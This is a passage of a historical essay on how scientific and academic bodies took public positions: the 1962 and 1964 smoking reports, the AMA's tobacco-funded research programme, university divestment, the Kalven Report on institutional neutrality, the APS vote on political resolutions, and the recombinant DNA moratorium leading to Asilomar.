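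The report contained both an assessment and policy recommendations, although the committee had agreed that it could only "suggest lines of action". It suggested seven: public education, limits on sales to children, limits on advertising, higher taxes, printed tar and nicotine figures, restrictions on smoking in public places, and clinics for people who wanted to quit. The College hired a publicist and held its first press conference. When a reporter said that a heavy smoker of 55 had only a one in 23 chance of lung cancer, Platt asked whether he would fly with an airline that crashed one plane in 23. The College had wanted to print 5,000 copies, but by autumn 1963 it had sold more than 33,000 in Britain and 50,000 in the United States.

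The government's response was much weaker. Ministers rejected the tax proposals and relied on health education and voluntary limits on advertising. Lord Hailsham, who led the cabinet committee on smoking, told manufacturers that it was "not the government's purpose to induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits". Ministers feared voters, most of whom had heard of the link with cancer but had not stopped smoking because of it. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and health warnings appeared on packets in 1971. Berridge argues that the report's larger effect was to get doctors and governments used to advising people about how they lived. She describes no comparable backlash against the College, which went on to publish more reports of the same kind.

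### The Surgeon General's committee

The College's report had a quicker effect in Washington. In June 1961 four American health organisations had asked President John F. Kennedy to appoint a commission on smoking, and he had declined. Luther Terry, the surgeon general and head of the US Public Health Service, tried again in April 1962 and gave seven reasons, one of which was the Royal College's report. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) reproduces the list. It is rare to find an official naming a learned body's statement as a reason for a decision. But Terry's proposal made no progress until 23 May, when a reporter asked Kennedy about smoking at a press conference and he had no answer ready. By 7 June Kennedy had approved the committee.

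Terry let every interested party help choose the committee's members. Health charities, medical associations, federal agencies and two tobacco industry bodies met in July 1962 and drew up a list of 155 scientists and doctors. Anyone who had taken a strong public position on smoking was ineligible. Each organisation could then strike out names "for whatever reason", which gave the cigarette companies a veto, though Peter Hamill, an official who helped make the final selection, said they did not use it. The Public Health Service chose ten men from the 150 names that remained. A congressman complained of a conflict of interest, but the veto probably helped the committee more than the industry, because companies that had accepted the members could hardly call them biased afterwards.

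Terry also split the work into two studies. The first would decide how dangerous smoking was, and the second, perhaps with different experts, would recommend what to do. The ten committee members spent 13 months on the first study, working with more than 150 consultants and reviewing some 7,000 articles. When an assistant surgeon general tried to hurry them in May 1963, they threatened to resign publicly.

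They judged whether an association was causal by five criteria:

- Consistency: different studies find the same association.
- Strength: people who are exposed fall ill much more often, and more so with heavier exposure.
- Specificity: the exposure predicts a particular disease and not just poor health in general.
- Temporal relationship: the exposure comes before the disease.
- Coherence: the association fits what else is known, such as the changes that pathologists saw in smokers' lungs.

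No single criterion was enough to establish causation. Specificity was the hardest to satisfy, because smokers also died more often of several other diseases. The committee considered all five criteria together and unanimously concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men. It also found that smokers' death rate was 70 per cent higher than non-smokers', according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

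Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964, when the stock market was closed. The committee had called smoking a hazard serious enough "to warrant appropriate remedial action", a phrase that committee member Charles LeMaistre proposed after the whole group had tried and failed for 20 minutes to agree on wording. The committee did not say what the action should be, and the second study never took place. By then Lyndon Johnson was president, and he needed the votes of tobacco-state congressmen for his civil rights bill and other plans.

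LeMaistre and colleagues attribute the industry's near silence in the following weeks to the quality of the report. They wrote it, so they are likely to think well of it, but surveys of doctors support them on the science. In 1960 about six in ten American doctors thought smoking caused lung cancer, and half of those said only "probably". In a 1965 government survey, more than nine in ten associated the two. The Public Health Service seems to have lost little credibility, but it made enemies in Congress, who threatened the small budget of its office on smoking year after year.

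### The American Medical Association and the cigarette companies

The American Medical Association (AMA) sent two representatives to the meetings that drew up Terry's list, but it did not endorse the committee's report. In December 1963, weeks before the report came out, the AMA approved its own research programme and contributed $500,000. Six cigarette manufacturers then offered $10 million more, which the AMA accepted with "no strings attached", according to *Cigarette Producers Donate $10 Million to AMA Research* (1964). The companies promised another $8 million in 1968.

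In February 1964 the Federal Trade Commission was considering compulsory warning labels. Blasingame (1964), in *Letter from Dr. F.J.L. Blasingame*, advised against them on the AMA's behalf, arguing that they would do little good because the hazards of "excessive smoking" were already "common knowledge". But in May the AMA sent its members a brochure that treated the danger as unproven. It called the main risks "suspected health hazards" and concluded: "Smoke if you feel you should, but be moderate."

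Many members objected. At the annual meeting that June, delegates submitted 12 resolutions in support of the surgeon general's findings, but the leadership conceded only a "significant relationship" between smoking and lung cancer. The AMA went no further for years, according to Solberg (1997) in *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation*. Solberg worked for Doctors Ought to Care, an anti-smoking group that had often fought the AMA, but he relied heavily on documents obtained in lawsuits. In 1968 an AMA official sent the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, the proofs of an unpublished editorial and suggested that one of the institute's pamphlets say the causes of cancer "remain obscure". According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *After 14 Years, AMA Admits the Surgeon General Was Right After All*, the AMA finally acknowledged the dangers in a 1978 report on the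 research, in which it also thanked the tobacco companies for their money.

The AMA was reluctant to speak out even before the industry's money arrived, so the money cannot fully explain its silence. In 1959 its journal published a rebuttal of an earlier surgeon general's warning, and by 1960 its own drug experts had twice opposed even a study of smoking. It also had political reasons. Two representatives of British tobacco manufacturers who visited in 1964 concluded that the AMA cared more about doctors' incomes than about their patients. Solberg suggests that it needed tobacco-state congressmen to help it fight Medicare, the federal health programme for the elderly. That explanation makes sense for 1964, but less so after Congress created Medicare in 1965.

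The money more convincingly explains why the silence lasted so long. It let the leadership answer critics by pointing to research in progress, and it gave the researchers a stake in continuing. Of the programme's 795 grants, at least 247 went to institutions represented on the committee that awarded them. Three of the surgeon general's ten experts who had found that cigarettes cause cancer, including LeMaistre, joined that committee. The programme they then oversaw helped the industry present the question as open.

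By 1971 the AMA's leaders wanted to leave the programme. Ernest Howard, its executive vice president, told a Tobacco Institute official that the programme was "a great liability" and had caused "further blackening of the AMA's image". Kornegay (1971) passed the official's confidential account to the chairman of Philip Morris in *Letter to Joseph F. Cullman, III*. When the programme ended in 1973, the two sides agreed not to announce it. Howard's remark is the best evidence that the delay damaged the AMA's reputation, because he had no reason to exaggerate the damage to a sponsor, but it is only one man's impression. The share of American doctors who belonged to the AMA fell substantially in later decades, but specialist societies were also drawing doctors away, and there is no good measurement of how many left because of tobacco.

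The AMA eventually became a committed opponent of smoking. It called for a complete ban on tobacco advertising in 1985, and in 1995 its journal devoted nearly half an issue to secret papers from a cigarette company, though the articles did not mention the AMA's own dealings with the industry. In 2017 the AMA described itself as a "proud supporter of anti-tobacco efforts" for the previous five decades, although it was still taking money from tobacco companies at the start of that period.

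### Sales, labels and smoking rates

Americans smoked 15 per cent fewer cigarettes in the three months after Terry's press conference, but only 5 per cent fewer over the whole of 1964. Consumption never returned to its 1963 peak of 4,345 cigarettes per adult, and by 2022 it had fallen to 759. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to just under 12 per cent in 2022, according to the government's health survey.

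The law changed more slowly. A week after the report came out, the FTC announced that it would require warnings, but Congress took over and passed a weaker law in 1965. The first proposals had mentioned cancer, heart disease and death. The industry got this weakened to "may be hazardous to your health" and persuaded Congress to stop states from requiring their own warnings, according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*. *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns* recounts that in 1967 the FTC told Congress the label had not reduced smoking. Sales had even risen in the first two months. Blasingame's prediction had been right on that narrow point, though the label was much vaguer than the one the FTC wanted. In 1970 Congress strengthened the wording and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971.

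Economists have tried to estimate how much the reports contributed to the decline in smoking. Kenneth Warner estimated in 1977 that events such as the 1964 report briefly cut consumption by 4 or 5 per cent, but that without the whole campaign against smoking, Americans would have smoked 20 to 30 per cent more by 1975. The effect of taxes is more predictable, since a 10 per cent rise in price typically reduces consumption by about 4 per cent in rich countries. In 1998 the largest manufacturers settled lawsuits with 46 states and raised prices sharply to pay for the settlement, and smoking fell again. These estimates probably understate the reports' effect, because legislators would have found it hard to justify taxes and bans without an agreed finding that cigarettes kill. But most of the decline came long after 1964, and the finding would probably have achieved much less without policies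 based on it.

### Universities as shareholders and grant-holders

Universities profited from tobacco shares long after their own scientists had shown that smoking was harmful. In the 1980s the group Doctors Ought to Care began pressing medical institutions to sell their tobacco shares. The AMA sold its shares in 1981. The University of Illinois did the same after a campaign in 1984, but Loyola University refused.

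Harvard first tried to persuade tobacco companies, writing in July 1988 to those in its portfolio about their marketing in poor countries. Its treasurer, Roderick MacDougall, asked how anyone could "influence tobacco companies by selling their stock" (Yoo, 1988, *Harvard Mulls Tobacco Divestment Because of Sales in Third World*). Some companies did not supply the information Harvard requested, while others rejected the World Health Organization's marketing code or disputed that smoking causes disease. In September 1989 Harvard decided to sell its tobacco stock. According to its own account (2024), it had concluded that it could not change the companies' behaviour as a shareholder, and it did not want to be associated with products that cause "a substantial and unjustified risk of harm to human health".

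Harvard finished selling its tobacco shares in March 1990, but the news came out only in May, in a letter from its president, Derek Bok, to three students. Also in May, the trustees of the City University of New York voted nine to two to sell about $3.5 million of tobacco shares (Lewin, 1990, *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco*). A Massachusetts health official thought Harvard's holdings had been worth at least $50 million, roughly 1 per cent of its endowment. A Philip Morris executive replied that shareholders could use any criteria they liked.

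Alan Blum, the founder of Doctors Ought to Care, thought the tobacco industry's research money mattered more than universities' tobacco shares. In a 1990 opinion piece, *Colleges Must Eliminate Tobacco Stocks From Their Portfolios*, he argued that the industry used selected findings from university research in advertisements and testimony to suggest that scientists still disagreed about smoking. He also recalled that when he raised tobacco shares at a seminar on ethical investment, a professor told him that "no one forces anyone to smoke". The group changed its mind only when Blum mentioned that Philip Morris had interests in South Africa.

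The AMA had defended the companies' grants by saying that the research was independent and might make cigarettes safer. Some scientists did use the money for work that had little to do with the industry's aims, and in 1970 the companies' own research directors complained that at least half of the programme was irrelevant to smoking. In the 2000s, when some departments at the University of California tried to refuse tobacco money, its academic senate held that academic freedom did not allow a majority to stop a colleague from accepting a lawful grant. Francis Low had made a similar argument for professors who took missile-defence money at MIT, and it applies equally to AI companies' grants today. The argument defends individual researchers well, but it does not justify the AMA's taking the money as an institution while advising the government on how to regulate the donors.

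## The Kalven Report and the disputes over Vietnam, 1967 to 1980

During wider protests over the Vietnam War, students at the University of Chicago demanded that their university stop using a bank because of where the bank invested. In 1967 the university's president asked a committee of professors to settle what part a university should play in politics. Their two-page answer, the Kalven Report, became the model for many of the neutrality policies that universities adopted after October 2023. Also in 1967, a physicist at Berkeley tried to give members of the American Physical Society (APS) a vote on the war.

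### The committee of 1967

In May 1966 Chicago's president, George Beadle, agreed to give draft authorities information, including class rank, about students who consented. More than 400 students held a sit-in at the administration building. According to a history in the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, 200 members of Students for a Democratic Society also rallied there against the university's dealings with the Continental Illinois National Bank, which had investments in apartheid South Africa. Both groups objected to the university's actions, and a statement would not have satisfied either of them.

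Early in 1967 Beadle appointed a committee of seven professors, chaired by Harry Kalven, a law professor who specialised in freedom of speech. Kalven favoured neutrality even though he fiercely opposed the war and supported the civil rights movement. The other members included the historian John Hope Franklin, the economist George Stigler, the geographer Gilbert White and Jacob Getzels, who studied education. The faculty's council approved the committee's report unanimously in June, and the university published it in November.

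The idea already had a long history at Chicago. William Rainey Harper said in 1901 that the university was no "disputant" on public questions, repeating a phrase that two of its professors had written in 1899.

### The argument for neutrality

The committee's reasoning, in the text that the University of Chicago published, comes down to four steps:

1. A university exists to discover, improve and spread knowledge, and it may examine every part of society, including society's values.
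2. To do this it needs great freedom of inquiry, independence from political pressure and "the widest diversity of views" among its members.
3. It is a community only for teaching and research. It has no way to reach a collective position on a public issue without inhibiting dissent, and if it takes one anyway, it does so "at the price of censuring any minority" that disagrees.
4. Criticising society is therefore a job for individual professors and students. The university is "the home and sponsor of critics" but does not act as a critic in its own right.

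The committee concluded that there was a "heavy presumption" against a university acting collectively or expressing opinions on the issues of the day, however appealing the cause. A presumption is weaker than a ban, and Kalven chose his words carefully. He distrusted absolute rules in his work on free speech, and once pencilled in a margin that freedom of speech was "almost an absolute".

Few people on either side dispute the first two steps. The third is the weakest, because a majority can outvote people without censuring them. Professors regularly vote on courses and degree requirements, and those who lose keep arguing. Chicago's council even voted for the Kalven Report, which commits the university to one side of a dispute about what universities are for.

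A defender can answer that those votes concern the running of the university, which people accept when they join. Chemists don't take university jobs on the understanding that colleagues will vote on a war in their name, and one who dislikes the result cannot easily find another job. This answer supports a weaker version of the third step, that a university can reach a collective position but has no authority from its members to do so. The weaker version does not depend on whether official statements frighten dissenters into silence, a question on which FIRE and the AAUP still disagree.

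### The exceptions and Stigler's comment

The committee allowed two kinds of exception. One is the mission exception, and Getzels pressed the Nazis' rise to power as an example. The committee also cited several smaller cases from Chicago's own history. The university had defended its professors' academic freedom when state and federal politicians were searching for communists in the 1940s and 1950s, and it had opposed a loyalty affidavit in a 1958 law on federal aid to students.

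The other exception covers the university's own conduct as an owner, employer and contractor, since it must decide how to use its money and buildings. The committee split over this exception. White argued that whenever the university's policies affected the wider community, it had "a responsibility to consider the ethical implications". Stigler thought any such duty would chill the freedom of professors and students.

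Kalven's son Jamie, a journalist, later went through the committee's papers. He recounts that his father responded to the split by telling the committee it could emphasise either the general principle or the exceptional cases, but could not do both effectively. The committee chose the principle and gave the exception a single sentence, which states that corporate activities may sometimes appear "so incompatible with paramount social values" that the university must carefully assess the consequences. It does not specify what the university should do after the assessment.

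Stigler signed the report but added a comment rejecting that sentence. He wanted the report to say that the university should conduct its business "with honor" but should not use that business "to foster any moral or political values", because this would damage its integrity as a home of intellectual freedom. His version is clearer than the committee's, but it depends on a sharp line between honour and morality. The committee had reviewed, among other experiences, the university's decision to reconsider how it rented out its off-campus housing. Students had protested in 1962 that some of these buildings excluded black tenants. Ending that practice was surely honourable, but it also fostered a moral value that many Chicago landlords then rejected.

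### Four objections

Critics of neutrality often say that silence takes a side. Defenders reply that if a university never comments on wars, nobody can infer anything from its failure to comment on a particular one. This is a good reply for a university that has been consistent, but once a university has condemned one invasion, people can read meaning into its silence about the next. Jamie Kalven has come to dislike the word "neutrality". At a public discussion in February 2025, reported in the Chicago Maroon's *Jamie Kalven Discusses the Kalven Report and Institutional Neutrality at Chicago Forum*, he suggested "institutional silence" instead. That term has the advantage of describing what the university does without implying that the effect is even-handed.

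A related objection is that a university acts in the world whatever it says. Beadle could not settle the question of class ranks by staying silent, since he had to either send them or refuse. Leaving the choice to each student was about as close to neutral as he could get, but it still helped the draft to operate. The committee answered this objection with the corporate exception. Stigler's alternative was to treat business purely as business, which at least gives administrators a rule they can follow.

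The exceptions are also open to interpretation, because the university itself decides when its mission is in danger. In 2016 The Algemeiner, a Jewish newspaper in New York, quoted Chicago as saying that it had consistently opposed academic boycotts and had issued statements against them since 2007. Those statements fit the mission exception well, because a boycott of foreign scholars restricts inquiry. In 2025 Jamie Kalven argued that the Trump administration was attacking universities so broadly that the report obliged Chicago to speak, but one could also see one of the administration's measures, a cut in what it paid towards the overheads of medical research, as an ordinary dispute about money. Applying the exception to a danger to everyone, such as nuclear war or an AI that people cannot control, would require the broadest reading, because such a danger threatens universities only as it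 threatens everything else.

Harry Kalven would probably have accepted some flexibility. His son Jamie believes that he expected the exceptions to develop as the common law does, with each case making the rule more precise. But that method requires judges who hear arguments and give reasons. Jamie Kalven complains that the report has "hardened into institutional dogma" and that administrators use it to end discussions that it was meant to encourage.

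Finally, critics say that neutrality serves those in power. This objection is most convincing for investments, because a university can buy shares without any moral argument, but students who want it to sell them must show that the case is exceptional. The objection is much weaker for statements, because trustees usually have the last word on what a university says officially. Students who wanted Chicago to take a position on Vietnam in 1967 might not have liked the one its trustees chose. Chicago had also used the mission exception against legislators, who were themselves in power.

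### South Africa and Darfur

The bank with South African investments was the first test of the corporate exception. Under Stigler's rule, the university should have chosen a bank by the quality and price of its services. White, by contrast, wrote to Kalven in March 1967 that where "the public significance is large", the university might withhold its participation or make enquiries that ordinary business would not require. He thought such cases would be rare. In the 1980s many American universities sold shares in companies that operated in South Africa, but Chicago did not, so it evidently did not consider apartheid such a case.

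The next large test came over Darfur, a region of western Sudan where government forces and allied militias had been killing civilians since 2003. Harvard, Yale, Stanford and several other American universities sold shares in companies linked to the Sudanese government. Brandeis University, near Boston, held no such shares directly but promised in April 2006 to avoid them. According to The Justice's *University will divest from Sudan* (2006), an assistant to the president explained, in language close to the Kalven Report's, that genocide "so clearly rises to an exceptional case" that it justified action.

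At Chicago the students who wanted divestment had studied the report closely and asked Jamie Kalven for permission to read his father's papers. They accepted the presumption against collective action and argued that genocide overcame it. As he understood their case, the university had a duty to do whatever it could to resist crimes against humanity, whether or not selling the shares would put pressure on Sudan. Harvard had reasoned similarly about its tobacco shares.

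Franklin, the last surviving member of the committee, supported the students. He called Darfur "the exceptional instance" and had "no difficulty in concluding" that divestment fitted the report's core values. More than 1,500 students and 110 faculty members signed the proposal, according to the students' own account in the Chicago Maroon. Jamie Kalven would not guess what his father would have thought, but he urged the trustees to consider that refusing an appropriate exception might weaken the principle.

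The president, Robert Zimmer, had recently come from Brown University, where he had been provost. In The Brown Daily Herald's *UChicago won't divest from Sudan, seeks alternatives* (2007), one of the Chicago students said they had written to remind Zimmer that he had voted for divestment at Brown. The student recalled that his reply began, "UChicago is not Brown."

On 2 February 2007 Zimmer announced that the trustees would keep their investment policy. They would also continue to take no position on issues that lacked "a direct bearing on the University", according to the text in the Chicago Maroon. The university set up a $200,000 fund for work by professors and students on Darfur and other international crises.

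The phrase "direct bearing" does not fit the corporate exception well. The committee had asked whether an investment was incompatible with society's most important values, and an investment connected with a massacre in Sudan can be incompatible with them even if the massacre has no bearing on Chicago. If an investment connected with genocide did not qualify for the exception, it is hard to think of one that would. In practice, the trustees therefore came close to Stigler's rule, which the other six members of the committee had declined to adopt.

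The trustees can fairly answer that the report requires only a careful assessment, and that they discussed the question at length before deciding. Outsiders could not check how careful those discussions were. Zimmer said that the university had only indirect holdings in companies linked to Sudan but would not name the companies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Schools Decide on Sudan Stocks*. If the holdings were small, selling them would have had little effect on Sudan, but it would also have cost the university little.

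Geoffrey Stone, a Chicago law professor, told a critic writing in the Chicago Maroon that the decision reflected a "deeper commitment to academic freedom" than other universities had shown. That would be true if professors at Yale or Harvard had become less free to disagree about Sudan after their universities sold the shares, but this seems unlikely, because selling shares quietly does not tell anyone what to think. Stone's argument is stronger as a prediction, since a university that sells for one cause will find it harder to refuse another. Chicago later faced demands over a hotel company accused of opposing unions, and both sides again based their arguments on the Kalven Report.

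Yale Daily News' *U. Chicago will not divest from Sudan* (2007) called the refusal a sharp departure from what other leading universities had done, and Chicago alderman Pat Dowell proposed a city council resolution condemning it. The university responded with *University reiterates stance on Sudan divestment in response to City Council resolution*, which referred readers to Zimmer's original memo. These complaints show that silence can annoy people just as much as a statement can, but nobody seems to have measured whether either choice affected public trust in a university.

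### Charles Schwartz's amendment

Physicists argued over many of the same points in 1967 and 1968, but they could put the matter to a vote. For most of its history, the APS had published journals, organised meetings and stayed out of public affairs. In a rare exception in 1948, it publicly criticised the House Un-American Activities Committee for attacking Edward Condon, a former APS president who ran the National Bureau of Standards. The New York Times called the criticism "unprecedented" for a society devoted to pure science (quoted in Gerjuoy, 2015, *The American Physical Society's Defense of Human Rights*).

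In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, wrote a letter to *Physics Today* urging physicists to oppose the Vietnam War. The editors rejected it because it did not concern "physics as physics". Schwartz recalled in an interview with Aaserud (1987, *Charles Schwartz*) that he then read the American Physical Society's rules and found that the only real power a small group of members had was to propose a change to its constitution.

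He collected 248 signatures, slightly more than 1 per cent of the society's 24,000 members. The proposed amendment, printed in Physics Today's *APS to Consider Whether It Should Discuss Public Issues*, would let 1 per cent of members petition to force a postal vote on a resolution about "any matter of concern to the society". A simple majority of those voting could pass such a resolution, but the amendment itself needed a two-thirds majority.

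Schwartz, in *Should APS Discuss Public Issues?*, gave two reasons for it. The first was that physicists already depended on political decisions, most obviously when they applied for government money, so it was absurd to pretend that physics was separate from politics. The second was that a society should speak in a crisis that threatened a general catastrophe, and he believed that Vietnam was one. He admitted that physicists had no "unique competence" to judge the war, but he said that they shared responsibility for it with everyone else and that people would take their silence for consent. The editors added a note saying that they did not wish their own silence to imply consent to everything in his letter.

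He and others also doubted that the society was as neutral as it claimed. Its president, Charles Townes, had invited President Lyndon Johnson to address a recent meeting in Washington. Chia-Gee Wang observed in *Discussing the APS amendment*, published in Physics Today, that the invitation had already broken the tradition of avoiding politics. Wang's point is fair, because Johnson was losing support over the war and had good reason to want a friendly audience of scientists.

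### The physicists' objections

Most of those who wrote to the magazine opposed the amendment, and their best arguments had little to do with the war. Lakin, in *More on APS and Public Issues*, pointed out that dissenters would not be able to resign, because physicists earned their living by publishing articles and giving papers, and anyone who left the society would lose the chance to speak at its meetings. Lewis Branscomb, who later became the society's president, wrote in the same issue that scientific societies had "monopolies on the effective means of scientific communication" and must not risk alienating any qualified member. Eugene Saletan's letter is evidence that people could oppose the amendment without supporting the government, since he had demonstrated against the war but still wanted the society to "remain pure".

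Other objections concerned competence. Harold McIntosh asked why the Democratic convention should not take a stand on whether quarks exist. After the ballot, the editor of Physics Today argued in *What We Are Not Against* that physicists should not exploit a "halo effect", in which the public trusts their opinions on unrelated subjects because they are good at physics. This is a serious objection to a resolution on Vietnam, since Schwartz himself claimed no special knowledge of the war. It is much weaker against a resolution on missile defence, because physicists know things about that subject that voters and politicians do not.

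Frederick Seitz, who would denounce the society's missile-defence statement in 1987, already opposed such statements. As president of the National Academy of Sciences, he warned in a letter printed beside those of Sponsler and Dank that political editors would take control of the journals. Karl Darrow, a former secretary of the society, estimated on the same pages that each vote would cost at least $2,000 and said it might endanger the society's tax exemption. He added that anyone who wanted to poll physicists could use the printed membership list and pay the postage.

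Supporters offered safeguards. Richard Hahn of Oak Ridge suggested requiring a two-thirds vote before a view counted as the society's own. Jay Orear, the chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, preferred to start with public issues that plainly involved physics. In an interview in the May 1968 issue of Physics Today, reported under *Niels Bohr Library at AIP Shows Faraday Memorabilia*, he mentioned the State Department's refusal to admit some invited foreign scientists and the University of California's management of weapons laboratories. A narrower amendment along these lines might have done better than Schwartz's.

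The society mailed the ballots in May 1968 with a statement from its council opposing the amendment. Peter Schmidt called this "electioneering at the polls", and nine physicists at Pittsburgh, including both supporters and opponents of the amendment, asked for a new vote. The complaint in *Electioneering at the polls*, by Schmidt, Montgomery and colleagues, was reasonable because nobody could reply to the council before members voted. But the statement probably did not decide the result, since members rejected the amendment by three to one, according to Casper in *Physicists and public policy*. Casper interpreted the vote to mean that a large majority did not want the society to take public positions on social issues.

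### What the society did instead

The defeat led some activists to organize on their own and slowly drew the society into public affairs. In January 1969 Schwartz and Martin Perl, a physicist at Stanford, founded Scientists for Social and Political Action, and about three hundred physicists attended its first meeting. That April the APS held a debate on a proposed anti-ballistic missile system, which more than two thousand people attended. The new group led 250 physicists on a march to the White House and sent delegations to the offices of more than sixty senators. *History of SESPA* (Fox, 1970) reports that physicists polled at the meeting opposed the missile system four to one. Those who attended may not have been typical, but the poll suggests that physicists could largely agree about a particular weapon while rejecting a general power to pass resolutions.

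In 1971 Robert March of the University of Wisconsin proposed another amendment, which would have committed the society to improving "the quality of life for all people" and to avoiding activities "judged to contribute harmfully" to human welfare. It failed by 4,388 votes to 3,579. Many members who liked the general idea objected to the word "judged", because the amendment did not specify who would judge.

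APS members agreed much more readily to discussion. They overwhelmingly approved a Forum on Physics and Society, which began work in January 1972, and in 1973 the council agreed to pay for two physicists to spend a year working in Congress. The forum's organisers sometimes struggled to get both sides represented. They could not find a member willing to defend the government's policy in Indochina at a session on the war, and nobody would defend official secrecy at a meeting in April 1973.

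By the end of the decade the society was taking positions as well. In 1975 it created a Panel on Public Affairs, which commissioned studies of subjects such as nuclear reactor safety. It also created a committee that wrote letters on behalf of persecuted scientists, mostly in the Soviet Union. APS News' *Consciousness Raising* (2000) records that the council also resolved to boycott states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of equality between the sexes. That subject was at least as far from physics as Vietnam. The council was now speaking on its own about the kind of matter on which the members had refused to give themselves the power to speak. When the council later supported nuclear arms control, President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, attacked it, much as opponents of the Schwartz amendment had predicted.

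### A different rule for scientific societies

The weakest step in the Kalven committee's argument is even weaker for a scientific society. A society has a mechanism for reaching a collective position, because its members elect a council and can vote on its constitution. Members also join voluntarily, as Standring pointed out in the dispute among political scientists. Lakin and Branscomb were right that leaving may damage a career, but a society can reduce that problem by keeping its journals and meetings strictly separate from its public statements.

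A society's field also limits the subjects on which it can claim expertise, while a university studies everything and has no such limit. Physicists can reasonably claim to know more than most people about reactors, weapons and energy, and Casper argued in 1974 that their society should help its members contribute on such matters. A rule that tied statements to the field would have excluded a resolution on Vietnam and the boycott over equal rights, but allowed a study of missile defence. It would not settle whether the society may recommend policies as well as report findings.

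Other societies had similar disputes. The Christian Century's *Historian with a cause* reports that when the American Historical Association voted down a motion against the war, the historian Howard Zinn seized a microphone to plead for another vote and John Fairbank wrestled it away. Eugene Genovese, a Marxist and a leading opponent of the war, spoke against the motion because he thought it would politicise the profession. Science for the People's *Report of the 16th Annual Biophysical Society Meeting* describes a session at which about 200 people voted by show of hands for an amnesty for draft resisters and five voted against. That vote was a poor guide to what the whole society thought, because it counted only people who attended a session on a political subject. The society's business meeting then shelved the resolution without debate.

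In the late 1980s the American Mathematical Society let its members vote on public issues. About 7,000 took part, nearly twice as many as usually voted for its officers, according to Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. They passed a resolution refusing to lend the Strategic Defense Initiative "a spurious scientific legitimacy", but with only 57 per cent of the vote, so the society took a position that more than two in five voters opposed. In 1968 Betsy Ancker-Johnson, a physicist at Boeing, had suggested a way to avoid this problem. Members of the American Physical Society would receive ballots on public questions through its bulletin, and the sponsors could tell officials how many physicists agreed with them, without claiming to speak for the society.

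## Recombinant DNA: a research moratorium and its aftermath, 1973 to 1982

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some of their own experiments, whereas the physicists and mathematicians who voted on Vietnam and missile defence were mostly judging what other people did. As far as anyone knows, all their colleagues complied. Seven months later a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, replaced the halt with safety rules. The main American funder of biology adopted the rules the next day, making them the fastest of the statements in this history to take effect.

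### What the biologists feared

To make recombinant DNA, researchers cut DNA from different organisms with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut it at particular points, and splice the pieces together. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that left "sticky" ends, which join to any DNA cut in the same way. Researchers could then attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, and put it into *Escherichia coli*, where it was copied as the bacteria multiplied. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists feared that an escaped strain might spread resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make a poison, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals.

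Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already faced this worry. In 1971 his laboratory was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that a cancer researcher, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into a gut bacterium. Berg asked other colleagues what they thought and postponed that part of the work. (Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, from 1975 to 1981, so he was writing partly about his own decisions.)

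### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In June 1973, at a Gordon Research Conference in New Hampshire, Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked the chairs to make time to discuss the dangers, and on the last morning those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), told the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a committee to recommend "specific actions or guidelines". Handler agreed and asked Berg to take charge, although the president of the Royal College of Physicians had turned down a similar request about smoking in 1956.

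Berg met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. He recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, then asked scientists everywhere to defer two types:

- Type 1: making plasmids that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains did not already have it.
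- Type 2: linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

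The letter began as the work of a few friends and became official only late in the process. Handler did not want it to look like private correspondence, so in May the academy made Berg's group one of its own committees. The academy's reviewers also shifted the letter's emphasis from the signatories' self-sacrifice to an appeal for everyone to join them. Cohen had not been at the MIT meeting and worried that a group without plasmid experts would single out his field. He threatened to write his own letter, and Berg invited him to sign. Cohen's and Boyer's names on the letter mattered because few people had more to lose from a halt.

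### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Berg had chosen the guests, who included a few lawyers. Sixteen journalists also attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference struggled for two days to agree on safety rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the working group on plasmids how many of its members had handled microbes that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little experience. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, proposed using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might have to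 pay if someone fell ill. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement.

Its central principle was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. The version they later published, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set four levels:

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
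| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside than outside, bacteria that survive poorly elsewhere |
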